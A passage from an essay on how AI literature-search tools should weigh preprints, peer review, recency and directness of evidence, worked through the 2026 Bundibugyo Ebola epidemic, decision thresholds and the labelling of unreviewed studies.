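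The tool works better if it groups the versions of each trial before ranking, using the kind of matching that the COVID-NMA team used. The model can then use the latest version and treat all the versions as one study. Grouping also matters when a journal retracts the article. If the tool removes only the retracted record, the two preprints stay in the corpus, and the model can keep citing the withdrawn finding as if it came from two independent sources.

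## The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic as a worked case

Readers can judge the COVID-19 examples with hindsight. In the 2026 epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, researchers are still running the trial that should settle the main vaccine question, so a literature-search AI has to answer without the trial's results.

Bundibugyo virus causes a form of Ebola disease, a severe and often fatal fever spread through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died. Scientists first identified the virus in Uganda in 2007, and it had caused only two known outbreaks before this one. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared the current outbreak on 15 May 2026, and the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) two days later. The WHO Director-General gave the toll on 17 November as more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). By 2 December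 the DRC had reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was larger.

No vaccine is licensed against Bundibugyo virus. The vaccine Ervebo is licensed against the related Zaire virus, which has caused most Ebola outbreaks, and the global emergency stockpile holds about 500,000 doses. A nurse in an affected town might well ask a search tool whether Ervebo would protect her against Bundibugyo.

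### The evidence on Ervebo in order

- **2011:** In an experiment on macaques, one dose protected three of four animals from a lethal Bundibugyo infection.
- **2 April 2025:** *Ebola virus vaccination elicits Ebola virus–specific immune responses* (2025) reported that the response to a different Ebola vaccine was specific to the Zaire virus.
- **28 May 2026:** Lhomme, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) posted *Cross-reactive Bundibugyo antibody responses after licensed Ebola vaccines* on medRxiv. The same day, the WHO (2026) called the evidence that Ervebo protects against other Ebola viruses "limited and inconclusive" and recommended using it only in research.
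- **25 June:** Halbrook, Merritt and colleagues (2026) posted a preprint of *Bundibugyo virus glycoprotein seroreactivity*, a study of people in the DRC who had received Ervebo in 2018.
- **Second half of July:** The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results from Lhomme and colleagues.
- **31 July:** Advisers to the WHO (2026) recommended a Phase 3 trial of Ervebo, the stage that tests whether a vaccine prevents disease.
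- **25 August:** The *Lancet* published the study by Halbrook and colleagues.
- **31 August:** New guidance from the WHO (2026) still found too little evidence to tell whether Ervebo protects people, and kept it within research protocols.
- **October:** The Tumaini trial in the DRC began testing Ervebo.
- **30 November:** Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) announced that a vaccine made for this virus, ChAdOx1 BDBV, had joined the trial.

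### Decisions that could not wait for the journals

Experts were using the first preprint within two weeks. On 9 June a research group, Filovirus CORC (2026), reviewed seven studies of cross-protection, including two preprints and two unpublished studies. It concluded from the human studies that the Ervebo vaccine produces antibodies against Bundibugyo virus, but at roughly a tenth or less of the level against Zaire virus. It therefore saw no value in new trials to measure antibodies, since researchers could test stored blood instead. Most of those human data had not yet appeared in a journal, so a panel limited to reviewed papers might have spent scarce time and money collecting them again.

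The *Lancet* published the second preprint after 61 days, about a third of the typical lag for COVID-19 preprints, but confirmed cases still rose from about 1,150 in late June to 5,794 in the DRC alone by 26 August, according to the WHO. Clinical Trials Arena's *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* reports that the advisers who met on 31 July considered published, preprint and unpublished studies together and, with one exception, agreed on the trial. Waiting for the *Lancet* article would have delayed them by 25 days. Besides the preprint, their reasons included new animal experiments and laboratory tests.

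Peer review doesn't seem to have changed the main result. Both versions reported that about half of the vaccinated people in one town had antibodies that recognised Bundibugyo virus.

### What the antibody studies measured

Lhomme and colleagues tested 179 blood samples from a vaccine trial in West Africa, measuring how brightly each sample glowed when its antibodies stuck to a protein from the virus. A month after vaccination with Ervebo, the median brightness was 282 for Bundibugyo and 1,788 for Zaire, so the response to Bundibugyo was about six times weaker. The journal version gives an eightfold gap after three months, according to CIDRAP's *Existing vaccines induce antibody response against the Ebola virus*.

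Halbrook and colleagues took blood seven times over five years from people in Mbandaka, in the west of the DRC, and Beni, in the east, which is now a centre of the epidemic. The table shows how many had antibodies that recognised Bundibugyo virus, using figures from Bender's *Evaluating Ebola Vaccine Against Current Bundibugyo Species* (2026).

| Time since vaccination | Mbandaka | Beni |
|---|---|---|
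| Before | 16 (3%) | 62 (10%) |
| 21 days | Little change | 283 (52%) |
| 6 months | Little change | 270 (54%) |
| 2.5 years | 16 (5%) | Falling, but above the starting level |
| 3.5 years | 116 (35%) | Falling, but above the starting level |

Bender reports 482 participants in Mbandaka and 505 in Beni. The Beni figure is probably too low, because 283 people can't be 52% of 505. UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Existing Ebola vaccine generates immune response to virus driving current DRC outbreak* (2026) reports a total of nearly 1,100 participants, which would put about 600 in Beni.

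The jump in Beni within three weeks looks like a response to the vaccine, but people in Mbandaka got the same vaccine and showed almost no rise for more than two years. The rise they eventually had came far too late for the 2018 dose to be a likely cause. Halbrook and colleagues suggest that exposure to other viruses in the family may explain some of the difference. If Ervebo mainly boosted immunity that people in Beni had from an earlier infection, it might do much less for someone who had never been exposed to such a virus.

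These antibodies also don't establish protection, even in Beni. Abhishek Prasad and Thomas Geisbert noted in a commentary published with the *Lancet* article that an antibody can stick to a virus without stopping it from entering cells. AlphaGalileo's *Is the licensed Zaire ebolavirus vaccine suitable to combat the current Bundibugyo* describes a July laboratory study that partly addresses this concern. Researchers built harmless particles carrying the surface protein of the current Bundibugyo virus. Most samples from vaccinated people blocked these particles from entering cells, though less well than they blocked particles with the Zaire protein.

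Nobody knows how much of either kind of antibody a person needs for protection, though Filovirus CORC notes that binding antibodies may predict protection better than neutralizing antibodies do. The cohort study couldn't establish a threshold because its five years of sampling ended about three years before the epidemic began, and it never compared rates of illness in vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

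A literature-search AI could also misread the numbers by comparing them across the two studies. Average brightness in Beni reached 6,678 after 21 days, about 24 times the 282 that Lhomme and colleagues reported. Brightness depends on the laboratory's materials and settings, and one figure is a mean while the other is a median, so the ratio doesn't show that people in Beni had 24 times as much antibody.

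### Why neither weight catches the problem

The *Lancet* article is new and peer reviewed, so the scoring formula from the section on ranking, with *a* at 0.3, a half-life of one year and *b* at 0.1, would have given it 99% of the available credit for date and review on 1 September. The 2011 macaque study would have received about 25%, all of it for peer review.

Yet the macaque study is closer to the question in one respect, because it measured whether animals survived infection. A GRADE panel could mark down either study for indirectness, the cohort because it measured the wrong outcome, though in the right people, and the macaque study because it used the wrong species. The macaque result is also very imprecise, since three survivors out of four are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

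Some evidence comes from vaccinated people who caught the virus. *Reconsidering the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP vaccine during the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak* (Kuppalli, Lokudu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of more than 1,000 confirmed patients in the DRC said they had received Ervebo, and all nine survived. About 26% of confirmed patients had died by then, and at that rate nine patients would all survive by chance roughly 7% of the time.

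They also describe eight health workers who probably caught the disease from one patient. The three vaccinated workers survived and the five unvaccinated ones died. If the vaccine made no difference, the chance that the three survivors would be the three vaccinated workers is 1 in 56.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the eight cases had no laboratory confirmation and a cluster with such a striking pattern is more likely to be reported. The national data may undercount vaccination among people who died, since only survivors can tell an interviewer about an old vaccination. Kuppalli and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the observations a reason for further research.

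Filovirus CORC recommended a case-control study as a better method. Researchers would compare the share of patients who had received Ervebo with the share among similar people who did not fall ill. More than 300,000 people in affected parts of the DRC had received the vaccine in earlier outbreaks, but many got it over five years ago, so a weak result might only mean that protection had worn off.

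### Using a vaccine before knowing whether it works

Kuppalli and colleagues wanted to offer Ervebo to health workers and study them at the same time. They argued that doses were available and that the vaccine would at least protect against the Zaire virus, which circulates in the same region. Prasad and Geisbert warned that vaccinated people might relax their precautions and spread the disease if the vaccine did not fully protect them. Both arguments are reasonable, and more antibody data would not resolve the disagreement.

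In August an international group released 70,000 doses of Ebola vaccine to the DRC. EMPHNET's *WHO and Africa CDC welcome the allocation of Ebola vaccines* reports that 20,000 were for a trial and 50,000 for health and frontline workers. It also states that nobody knows whether Ervebo protects people against Bundibugyo. A search tool that retrieved only the headline could easily treat the shipment as proof that the vaccine works against Bundibugyo.

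The Tumaini trial should provide direct evidence. It offers vaccines to contacts of confirmed patients, an approach called ring vaccination, and tests whether the vaccines prevent severe disease or death, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*. Ervebo could skip the earlier trial stages because previous use had produced extensive safety data.

### What three search rules would have answered

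The table shows how three simple systems would probably have answered the nurse. These answers are reasoned guesses based on the dates above, not output from real tools. The newest-first and reviewed-only systems work as they did in the COVID-19 comparison. The directness-first system searches preprints, journals and trial announcements, gives priority to evidence about Ervebo, Bundibugyo virus and disease in people, and checks the risk of bias.

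| Date | Newest first | Reviewed only | Directness first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Possibly: vaccinated people have antibodies that recognise the virus (Lhomme preprint) | Probably not, from the 2025 paper on another vaccine, or probably yes, from the 2011 macaques | Unknown in people; the vaccine protected three of four macaques |
| 1 September | Possibly: about half of those vaccinated in Beni had such antibodies (*Lancet* article) | The same answer from the same article | Unknown; the few reports of vaccinated patients are too unreliable |
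| 1 December | Possibly, from the *Lancet* article or a later antibody study | Possibly, from the same kind of evidence | Unknown; the Tumaini trial has been testing Ervebo since October |

On 1 September the newest-first and reviewed-only systems agree, so comparing them would give false reassurance. "Possibly" is a fair description of the evidence, but a model could drop the caveat, or a nurse who reads that half of vaccinated people have antibodies could conclude that half are protected.

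Adding official documents to the newest-first system would help only sometimes. On 1 June it would have retrieved the hopeful preprint and the WHO's cautious statement, both dated 28 May. On 1 September it would have retrieved the WHO guidance from the day before and answered correctly. On 1 December its newest source could have been the announcement about ChAdOx1 BDBV, a different vaccine.

Relying on directness can also mislead. Without the check for bias, the third system would have favoured the evidence from the eight health workers in September, because they apparently had the disease, and might have told the nurse that Ervebo saves lives.

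All three systems also need to find the papers. Lhomme and colleagues call the vaccine rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP in their abstract and never use the name Ervebo. A keyword search would have to add the scientific name to the nurse's question or risk ranking the paper too low.

### How many cases there are

The newest source is usually the right one for current case numbers. These numbers come from situation reports, which are short official updates on an outbreak. The DRC issues them daily, and the WHO publishes its own updates about every two weeks. They are neither preprints nor journal articles, so a tool that searches only PubMed won't find them.

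Journal papers repeat the same counts later. *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*, published on 5 November, reported 7,890 confirmed cases in the DRC, which was the figure for 23 September. By the publication date, the true count was nearly 11,000. A system restricted to peer-reviewed sources that used the paper on 2 December would have given a count 37% too low.

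*Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* appeared on 6 October but analysed only the first 61 situation reports, which would take it to about mid-July. Confirmed cases more than tripled between then and publication. Anyone who took "decelerating growth" in the title to describe October would have been relying on data almost three months old.

Peer review can do little to verify such counts, because reviewers have no independent count to compare them with. It can also miss simpler errors. *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness*, a review published on 28 August, dates the end of Uganda's outbreak to 28 July, while the November paper gives 27 August. The later date is almost certainly right, because Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July and countries normally wait 42 days before declaring an outbreak over.

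A recency weight should use the date of the data, which may be well before the publication date. Epicentre's announcement of 30 November gives "over 12,100" cases. Herriman (2026), in *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1*, reports 12,484 for the following day, with only 58 of them new. At about 60 new cases a day, Epicentre's figure was roughly six days old. The WHO's figures for 17 November also differ. The Director-General spoke of more than 5,400 deaths, while the written update gave 5,678.

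Estimates of the disease's fatality rate have changed even more. Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, reported 378 confirmed cases and 63 deaths by 2 June, a fatality rate of 17%. By 2 December the rate was 49.5%. Some patients in the June count had not yet had time to recover or die, so the early rate was bound to be too low. A tool that quoted the June rate in December would understate the risk by about two-thirds.

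### Whether the outbreak was under control

Officials disagreed about what the counts meant. The WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that in August the committee called the continuing rapid growth "of grave concern". By 21 September the DRC's health minister was describing the outbreak as "under control". The WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention disputed this, according to IFLScience's *Record-Breaking Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak "Still Serious" And Not Fully Controlled* (2026).

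The table shows the average daily rise in the official totals between counts. The first count, from the WHO, was 3,605 cases and 1,587 deaths on 30 July.

| Period in 2026 | New confirmed cases per day | New confirmed deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July to 26 August | 81 | 44 |
| 26 August to 23 September | 75 | 36 |
| 23 September to 17 November | 68 | 34 |
| 17 November to 2 December | 62 | 35 |

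New cases were falling slowly, which gave some support to the minister's view that the worst had passed, but deaths have barely changed since September. One possible reason is that health teams are missing more patients until they die. Of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres. Another is that more of the spread is now in North Kivu, where a larger share of patients die. Either way, "under control" was too strong, because teams were still following up only 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%, and the virus was spreading in 44 health zones on 2 December.

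A system that ranks the newest sources first could have quoted either the minister or the WHO in September, depending on the hour of the search. In November it might have found The Straits Times' *UN hails progress in Ebola response, cites insecurity as biggest challenge* (2026). The headline sounds encouraging, but the officials also warned that the disease was reaching more remote and dangerous areas. A system limited to peer-reviewed papers would have had no current source. The dispute is about how to interpret the counts, so a useful answer would give the latest figures with their date and say which officials disagreed.

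## Choosing weights by the decision at stake and telling the reader

The nurse who asks whether Ervebo would protect her has decisions to make even if nobody knows the answer. She would need little evidence to justify accepting a dose, since the vaccine has a good safety record, but a great deal to justify taking off her protective clothing around patients. A fixed weight for recency or review status treats both decisions alike.

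### Four positions on what to search and trust

The most cautious position is to search only peer-reviewed papers and official guidelines. The best argument for it is that an identifiable person should be responsible for checking a study before doctors rely on it, because a search tool can't inspect the raw data and a doctor between patients won't read the methods. Restricting the sources can also make answers more consistent. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint, *Evaluating Online Search LLMs With and Without Whitelisting for Evidence-Based Neurology*, that limiting the search to two neurology sites halved the variability of the answers. They also report that, for the weakest model, citing even one non-professional source halved the odds of a higher rating.

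Tests can easily overstate how well this idea works, though. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that ranks documents partly by how reliable their type of source is. Its test collection has 120 health documents, ten of which the researchers filled with misleading claims. All ten are labeled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", so a system could rank them lower from the labels alone. The same system would have rated the Surgisphere paper as highly reliable because it was published in the *Lancet*.

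Putting the newest source first can help because an old study may concern a different virus, a problem peer review can't fix. But sorting by date can also bury the relevant document. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested several systems on 130 questions about facts that had changed. Sorting by date cut outdated answers from 36.1% to 0.8%, but the system attempted only 72 of the questions, and its overall accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.8%. Recent statements about other subjects probably crowded out the one it needed. Having a language model rerank the results by recency didn't help either, since 41.5% of those answers were outdated. The data were not medical, but an outbreak produces the same crowding when hundreds of new papers mention the virus and only one concerns the drug in question.

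*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) makes the best argument for admitting preprints with a label. It models a field in which some papers repeat an AI's mistaken conclusion, and reviewers who rely on AI turn away some of the careful papers that disagree. An AI summary then sides with the majority of the papers it can read. It reaches the right conclusion as long as

*s < 1 − 1 ÷ (q × (1 + r))*

where *s* is the share of papers that repeat the AI, *q* is the chance that a careful paper is right, and *r* is the chance that reviewers accept a dissenting paper. Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time. If reviewers accept half of the dissenting papers, the summary goes wrong once about 17% of papers repeat the AI. If the summary draws on every preprint, *r* is 1 and the limit rises to 37.5%. The label still tells human readers which papers nobody has checked.

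The model counts papers but does not account for their quality, and a preprint server is easier to flood than a journal. In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unreviewed review articles and position papers in computer science after a surge of AI-generated submissions. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) proposes that AI research use dated preprints for current results and journals for claims meant to last. That would suit outbreak research too, but only if readers understand what the preprint label means.

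The remaining position lets the weights depend on the question. The same preprint can be good enough for one decision and far too weak for another, and some facts go out of date in days while others never do. However, the system has to identify what the user is deciding, and outsiders will find a flexible rule harder to audit than a simple ban on preprints. This position still has the strongest case if the builders write the rule down. It also requires labeling each source, since readers can't weigh a source without knowing what it is.

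### When acting on a finding is worthwhile

Let *p* be the probability that a finding is true. Let *B* be the net benefit of acting on it if it is true, and *H* the net harm of acting on it if it is false. Acting does more good than harm on average when

*p × B > (1 − p) × H*

which is the same as

*p > H ÷ (B + H)*

The right-hand side is the threshold that the evidence has to clear. The 57% in the earlier dexamethasone example came from this formula.

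In a hypothetical case, a preprint from one hospital reports that patients with a new virus suffer a dangerous immune overreaction in their second week of illness. The study is small and observational, so a sensible reader gives the claim a 40% chance of being true. The hospital could respond by checking patients' oxygen levels more often in the second week, which takes only some nursing time and can stop at any moment, or by giving every patient a toxic drug that suppresses the immune system.

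| Per 1,000 patients | Extra oxygen checks | Toxic drug |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved if the claim is true | 5 | 20 |
| Lives lost if the claim is false | 0.1 | 30 |
| Threshold for acting | 2% | 60% |
| Average result when *p* is 40% | 1.9 lives saved | 10 lives lost |

The hospital should start the checks today but not use the drug, although the drug could save four times as many lives. If a large randomised trial of the drug later raised *p* to 90%, giving the drug would save 15 lives per 1,000 on average. The hospital should then start using it, even if the trial was still a preprint.

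Peer review changes the decision only when *p* is already close to the threshold. If a journal's acceptance raised *p* for the small study from 40% to 45%, the drug would still be a bad idea. The large trial would clear the threshold whether or not a journal had accepted it. The weight given to review status should therefore be modest and matter most in borderline cases.

Nobody can measure *p* exactly, but a rough range is often enough. Any value from 10% to 50% would justify the oxygen checks but not the drug. The best starting estimate is how often similar claims have held up. Several drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, looked promising in small COVID-19 studies and then failed in large trials, so *p* should start fairly low for a small study of a new drug.

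*B* and *H* are harder for a search system because they depend on the patient. Someone who is likely to die without treatment has less to lose from a toxic drug than someone who is likely to recover at home. Patients also differ in which risks they will accept. The system can estimate how good the evidence is and describe the possible harm, but the doctor and patient have to make the final judgment.

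### Adding the option of waiting

If a hospital can start and stop a treatment, waiting for peer review is effectively a decision not to treat the patients who arrive before the review is finished. The hospital could instead treat them and stop if the reviewers find a serious fault. The two options differ only in the outcome for those patients, and the same threshold for treatment applies to them.

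Waiting is a real option when acting is hard to undo. Nobody can take back a vaccination, and a health department that spends its budget on the wrong drug may have nothing left for the right one. Let *D* be the benefit lost through delay if the finding is true, and *c* the chance that the wait exposes a false finding. Assume that the check never rejects a true one. Waiting then beats acting now when

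*(1 − p) × c × H > p × D*

Suppose a health department is deciding whether to give 1,000 health workers a vaccine made for a related virus. If the vaccine works against the new virus, vaccinating now saves 20 lives. If it doesn't, vaccinating now causes 10 deaths through side effects and relaxed precautions. Based on the evidence, the probability *p* that it works is 60%. The department could wait a month for peer review, which would catch a false finding 30% of the time, or wait longer for a second trial, which would catch one 90% of the time.

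| Choice | Lives saved if true | Average lives lost if false | Average net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate now | 20 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Wait for peer review | 17 | 7 | 7.4 |
| Wait for a second trial | 15 | 1 | 8.6 |

With these numbers, waiting for peer review is worse than acting at once, but waiting longer for a second trial is better than either, because what people learn from a delay matters more than its length. The 30% figure for peer review is a guess.

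### How fast different facts go out of date

Date should count only as far as the facts may have changed. One way to do this is to multiply *p* by the chance that the finding still applies, which halves with every half-life:

*p today = p when new × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)*

This rule can lower a finding's standing for being old but never raises it for being new, so a two-day-old preprint on lung anatomy gets no advantage over a textbook. This is safer than adding points for recency, because changing only the half-life can then reverse the order of two old papers.

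The half-lives in the table are again only illustrations.

| Kind of fact | Half-life | Weight left after 30 days | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case counts in an outbreak | 7 days | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect of a drug on one variant | 180 days | 89% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Anatomy | 100 years | 100% | 99% | 97% |

A large trial of a variant-specific drug might start with a *p* of 90%. After a year, *p* would be 22%, well below the 60% threshold for the toxic drug in the example. The *p* of an equally old dexamethasone trial should fall much less, because dexamethasone acts on the patient's inflammation and not on the virus.

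Some experimental evidence supports using different decay rates. *Chronofy* (2026) found that the best rate ranged from 0 for stable diagnoses to 10 for political events, and that simply favouring the newest record made retrieval worse. Its tests of the system's parts supplied the correct dates, so the results are an upper bound. In real use, the system identified the dates a question referred to only 37.8% of the time. A medical tool would have the same trouble with "does this drug work now?", which names neither a date nor a variant.

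Builders also need a way to set the half-lives. *Not All Memories Age the Same* uses survival analysis to estimate them from how long earlier values lasted before being replaced. This works for case counts, which have a long history. A virus in its third week has no such history, so the builder would have to borrow a half-life from a related virus and revise it.

The half-life also depends on how precise an answer the user needs. The DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases on 2 December and was adding about 62 a day, so a count from a week earlier would have been about 3.5% too low. That is accurate enough for a journalist describing the epidemic's size, but useless for a health team checking whether new cases rose this week.

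Gradually reducing a finding's weight as it ages doesn't suit many medical facts, because they change suddenly. Several antibody drugs for COVID-19 lost most of their effect when the Omicron variant arrived. A better system would keep a variant-specific finding at nearly full weight until a new variant takes over, then cut the weight sharply. Someone would have to tell the system when the new variant has taken over.

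### Steps a system can run

A system could apply these ideas in six steps. Each leaves a way to fail.

1. Link the versions of each study and use the latest one, as the COVID-NMA team did. Page labels are a poor shortcut. The page for the preprint by Masanneck and colleagues links to the published article and still warns that the work is not peer reviewed. Even good matching will miss two papers that report some of the same patients under different titles and authors.

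2. Check every source for retractions, withdrawals and expressions of concern on the day of the question. The system has to look these up, because a language model's memory is no substitute. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly answered that an article had not been retracted 82% to 88% of the time. They seldom made the opposite mistake, with at most 55 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles. A lookup still can't catch a bad paper that no journal has retracted, as with the Gautret study for more than four years.

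3. Judge how the researchers designed the study and how directly it fits the question, including whether the facts have changed since they collected the data. This gives a first estimate of *p*. A fraudster can describe an excellent design, so the estimate may be far too high.

4. Look for independent confirmation. In a survey of 3,759 researchers, Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, found that people judging a preprint cared a lot about open data and materials and about independent verification, and less about who wrote it or what colleagues thought of it. Two studies may look independent and not be. Surgisphere supplied the records for papers in two leading journals, and several observational studies can share the same bias.

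5. Consult current official guidance, and record its date and country. Official advice may be late, or may reflect politics more than evidence.

6. Compare *p* with the threshold for the decision, then answer or decline. The model can still garble the result. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary search results on 3,611 health questions. The Overviews contained inaccurate or misleading information about a fifth of the time, and their own citations often failed to support them, especially on harder questions.

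Declining to answer also has a downside, because the doctor still has to act. The system should therefore give the best-supported interim measure, such as the extra oxygen checks, and describe the evidence that would settle the question. It should also decline only the part it can't answer. If a doctor asks about a drug's dose and benefit, for example, the dose may be settled even if the benefit isn't.

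The order of these steps also matters. If the system looked for confirmation before linking versions, a preprint and its journal article could appear to confirm each other. If it consulted official guidance first, the model might interpret the studies in light of that guidance and miss a conflict between the two.

### When official advice is late, hasty or disputed

Official guidance is often the best single source. Throughout the Ebola epidemic, the WHO's statements on Ervebo were more accurate than a quick reading of the antibody studies would have been. A guideline panel can read every trial in full and weigh cost and supply, which a search tool can hardly do in a few seconds.

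But panels take time to act on new evidence. The American panel backed dexamethasone nine days after the June 2020 announcement, and the WHO took 78 days, issuing its formal recommendation on 2 September. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that guidelines can go out of date in the years between revisions, and that recommended drugs and diagnostic thresholds differ by country. A model trained mostly on American text may give American advice to a doctor elsewhere.

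Officials can also move too fast. The FDA's emergency authorisation of hydroxychloroquine lasted eleven weeks, and a search tool that always followed the agency would have endorsed the drug throughout.

Disputed advice is a harder problem, because a system can't solve it by updating more often. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had said that studies showed no connection. According to Axios (2025), a spokesman for the health department said the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed up with an asterisk, because of an agreement between the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. A system that retrieved only the heading could have given a different answer from one that retrieved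 the text below it.

The health department changed the childhood vaccine schedule in January 2026. Cassidy, a doctor, objected that the change was "based on no scientific input on safety risks", Axios reported. In August, President Trump ordered further changes and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own closed-door research had not yet found evidence of a link.

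The government then launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". The next day, CBS News published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). Céline Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist, had asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs.

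One doctor's 37 questions can't give a reliable error rate, but they do show that limiting a chatbot to official sources does not guarantee correct answers. A wrong answer could come from a faulty official page or from a model that misread a sound one, and the two problems need different remedies. Official sources can also contradict the officials in charge of them. Popular Information's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026) reports that America.gov used CDC material to correct Trump's claim that the country required "72 jabs" for children.

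The chatbot's answers also changed within hours. According to Popular Information, it answered a question about grocery prices on the morning of the launch, refused that afternoon and was answering such questions again by evening. On the first day it answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election, but declined it a day later. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings. Neither question was about health, but a doctor who relied on such a service could lose an answer overnight without any change in the evidence.

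A search system can keep dated copies of official pages so that changes are visible. When advice changes, it can look for the studies behind the change and give the new advice less weight if it finds none. It can also compare advice from several national bodies and the WHO. Smaller countries often adopt the WHO's advice, so agreement is reassuring only if the bodies reviewed the evidence separately. If they disagree, the answer should name the bodies and give their reasons.

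The model must still apply the new advice correctly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) gave models an old recommendation and the evidence from a newer guideline, each with its year, and asked for an updated recommendation. The models often failed. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* points out that models can err either by relying too heavily on what they learned in training or by following a flawed document. Readers can easily catch some of these mistakes if the answer quotes the recommendation it relies on and gives its date.

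### Whether readers understand the label

Most people don't know what a preprint is. Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) ran three studies in the United States in 2021 for *Public understanding of preprints*. Participants read a news article about unreviewed COVID-19 research, on either Mardi Gras as a cause of infections or mixing brands of booster vaccine. The researchers randomly assigned them a version that disclosed that the study was a preprint or one that didn't, then asked all of them what they took "preprint" to mean. They analysed 1,689 answers.

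| What the answer mentioned | Students | General public |
|---|---|---|
| The study has not been peer reviewed | 20% | 5% |
| Any correct feature: not peer reviewed, posted publicly or not yet in a journal | 28% | 10% |
| Any correct feature, or at least that the findings are preliminary | 43% | 17% |

One participant thought "preprint" meant "easier for the reader to understand". Another thought it meant that scientists generally agreed on the finding and it was almost ready to print, a misreading that would make the label worse than having no label. Including a definition in the article helped the students but not the general public.

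A longer explanation may work better. Fleerackers and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which five groups of people found preprints as credible as reviewed papers, even when a short statement said the preprints had not been peer reviewed. They found the research less credible only when the statement came with a fuller description of peer review. The two findings are compatible, since people can respond to an explanation without being able to define "preprint" later. Neither finding shows whether readers would make better decisions, and readers would be wrong to find a preprint like RECOVERY's less credible.

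News reports have the same problem. Fleerackers and colleagues cite several studies in which much of the early coverage of COVID-19 preprints mentioned that the work was a preprint or not peer reviewed. But *Using an expert survey and user feedback to construct PRECHECK*, which describes a checklist to help non-scientists judge preprints, notes that many reports didn't explain what that implied. *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19* scored stories by how many of three cues they included, which is more informative than recording only whether a story used the word "preprint".

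Preprints may also have been a smaller part of the news than this research suggests. *Making science public*, a review of how journalists use open research, cites a finding that the five COVID-19 papers with the most media coverage had all been peer reviewed. Journalists in several countries said they relied mainly on reviewed papers and interviews with local scientists. A chatbot that searches preprint servers directly could therefore show the public more unreviewed research than newspapers did, and no reporter would have asked an outside expert about it.

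*Preprints in times of COVID19* argues that the word "preprint" is itself a problem because it implies that a journal will print the paper and sounds like "Epub ahead of print", a label for papers that reviewers have already approved. It suggests "manuscript awaiting peer review" or "unrefereed manuscript" instead. But the first is misleading for the roughly one in three life-science preprints that never reach a journal, and many readers won't know the word "unrefereed". A plain sentence avoids both problems: "No journal has accepted this study, and outside experts may not have checked it."

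### Two model answers

This answer is for a hospital doctor who asks on 23 June 2020 whether to give a corticosteroid to patients with COVID-19:

> The evidence supports giving dexamethasone for COVID-19 to patients who need oxygen or a ventilator, at 6 mg a day for up to 10 days, but not to patients who need neither. In RECOVERY, a randomised trial with 6,425 hospital patients in this comparison, the drug cut deaths within 28 days by about a third among those on ventilators and about a fifth among those on oxygen alone. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit, and the drug may have harmed them. The trial report is a preprint from 22 June that no journal has accepted yet, and no other large trial has confirmed the result. British guidance has supported the drug since 16 June, but the American treatment panel does not yet recommend it, and the WHO still advises against routine corticosteroids,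 largely because of studies of SARS and other infections.

The first paragraph gives the action because the evidence meets the threshold. If the only evidence were the 80-patient comparison described at the beginning, that paragraph should instead advise against using the drug outside a trial. The answer also gives the reason for the WHO's advice, so the doctor can see that the advice is based on indirect evidence.

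The next answer is for a man in an affected part of the DRC who asks on 2 December 2026 whether the Ebola vaccine he had in 2019 still protects him:

> You can't count on that vaccine, Ervebo, because nobody knows yet whether it protects people against the kind of Ebola that is spreading now. You should still take every precaution. You should not touch the blood or other body fluids of anyone who is ill or has died, and you should call the local health team at once if you get a fever or have been close to someone with Ebola. Some vaccinated people have antibodies that recognise this virus, but that does not mean they are safe. A trial that started in October is testing the vaccine. The WHO's latest advice on it is from 31 August.

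Relaxing his precautions would save the man a little trouble if the vaccine works but could kill him if it doesn't, so the chance that it works would have to be close to 100% to justify relaxing them. Journals have published the main antibody studies, but the answer leaves out peer review because calling them "peer reviewed" might give him false confidence.

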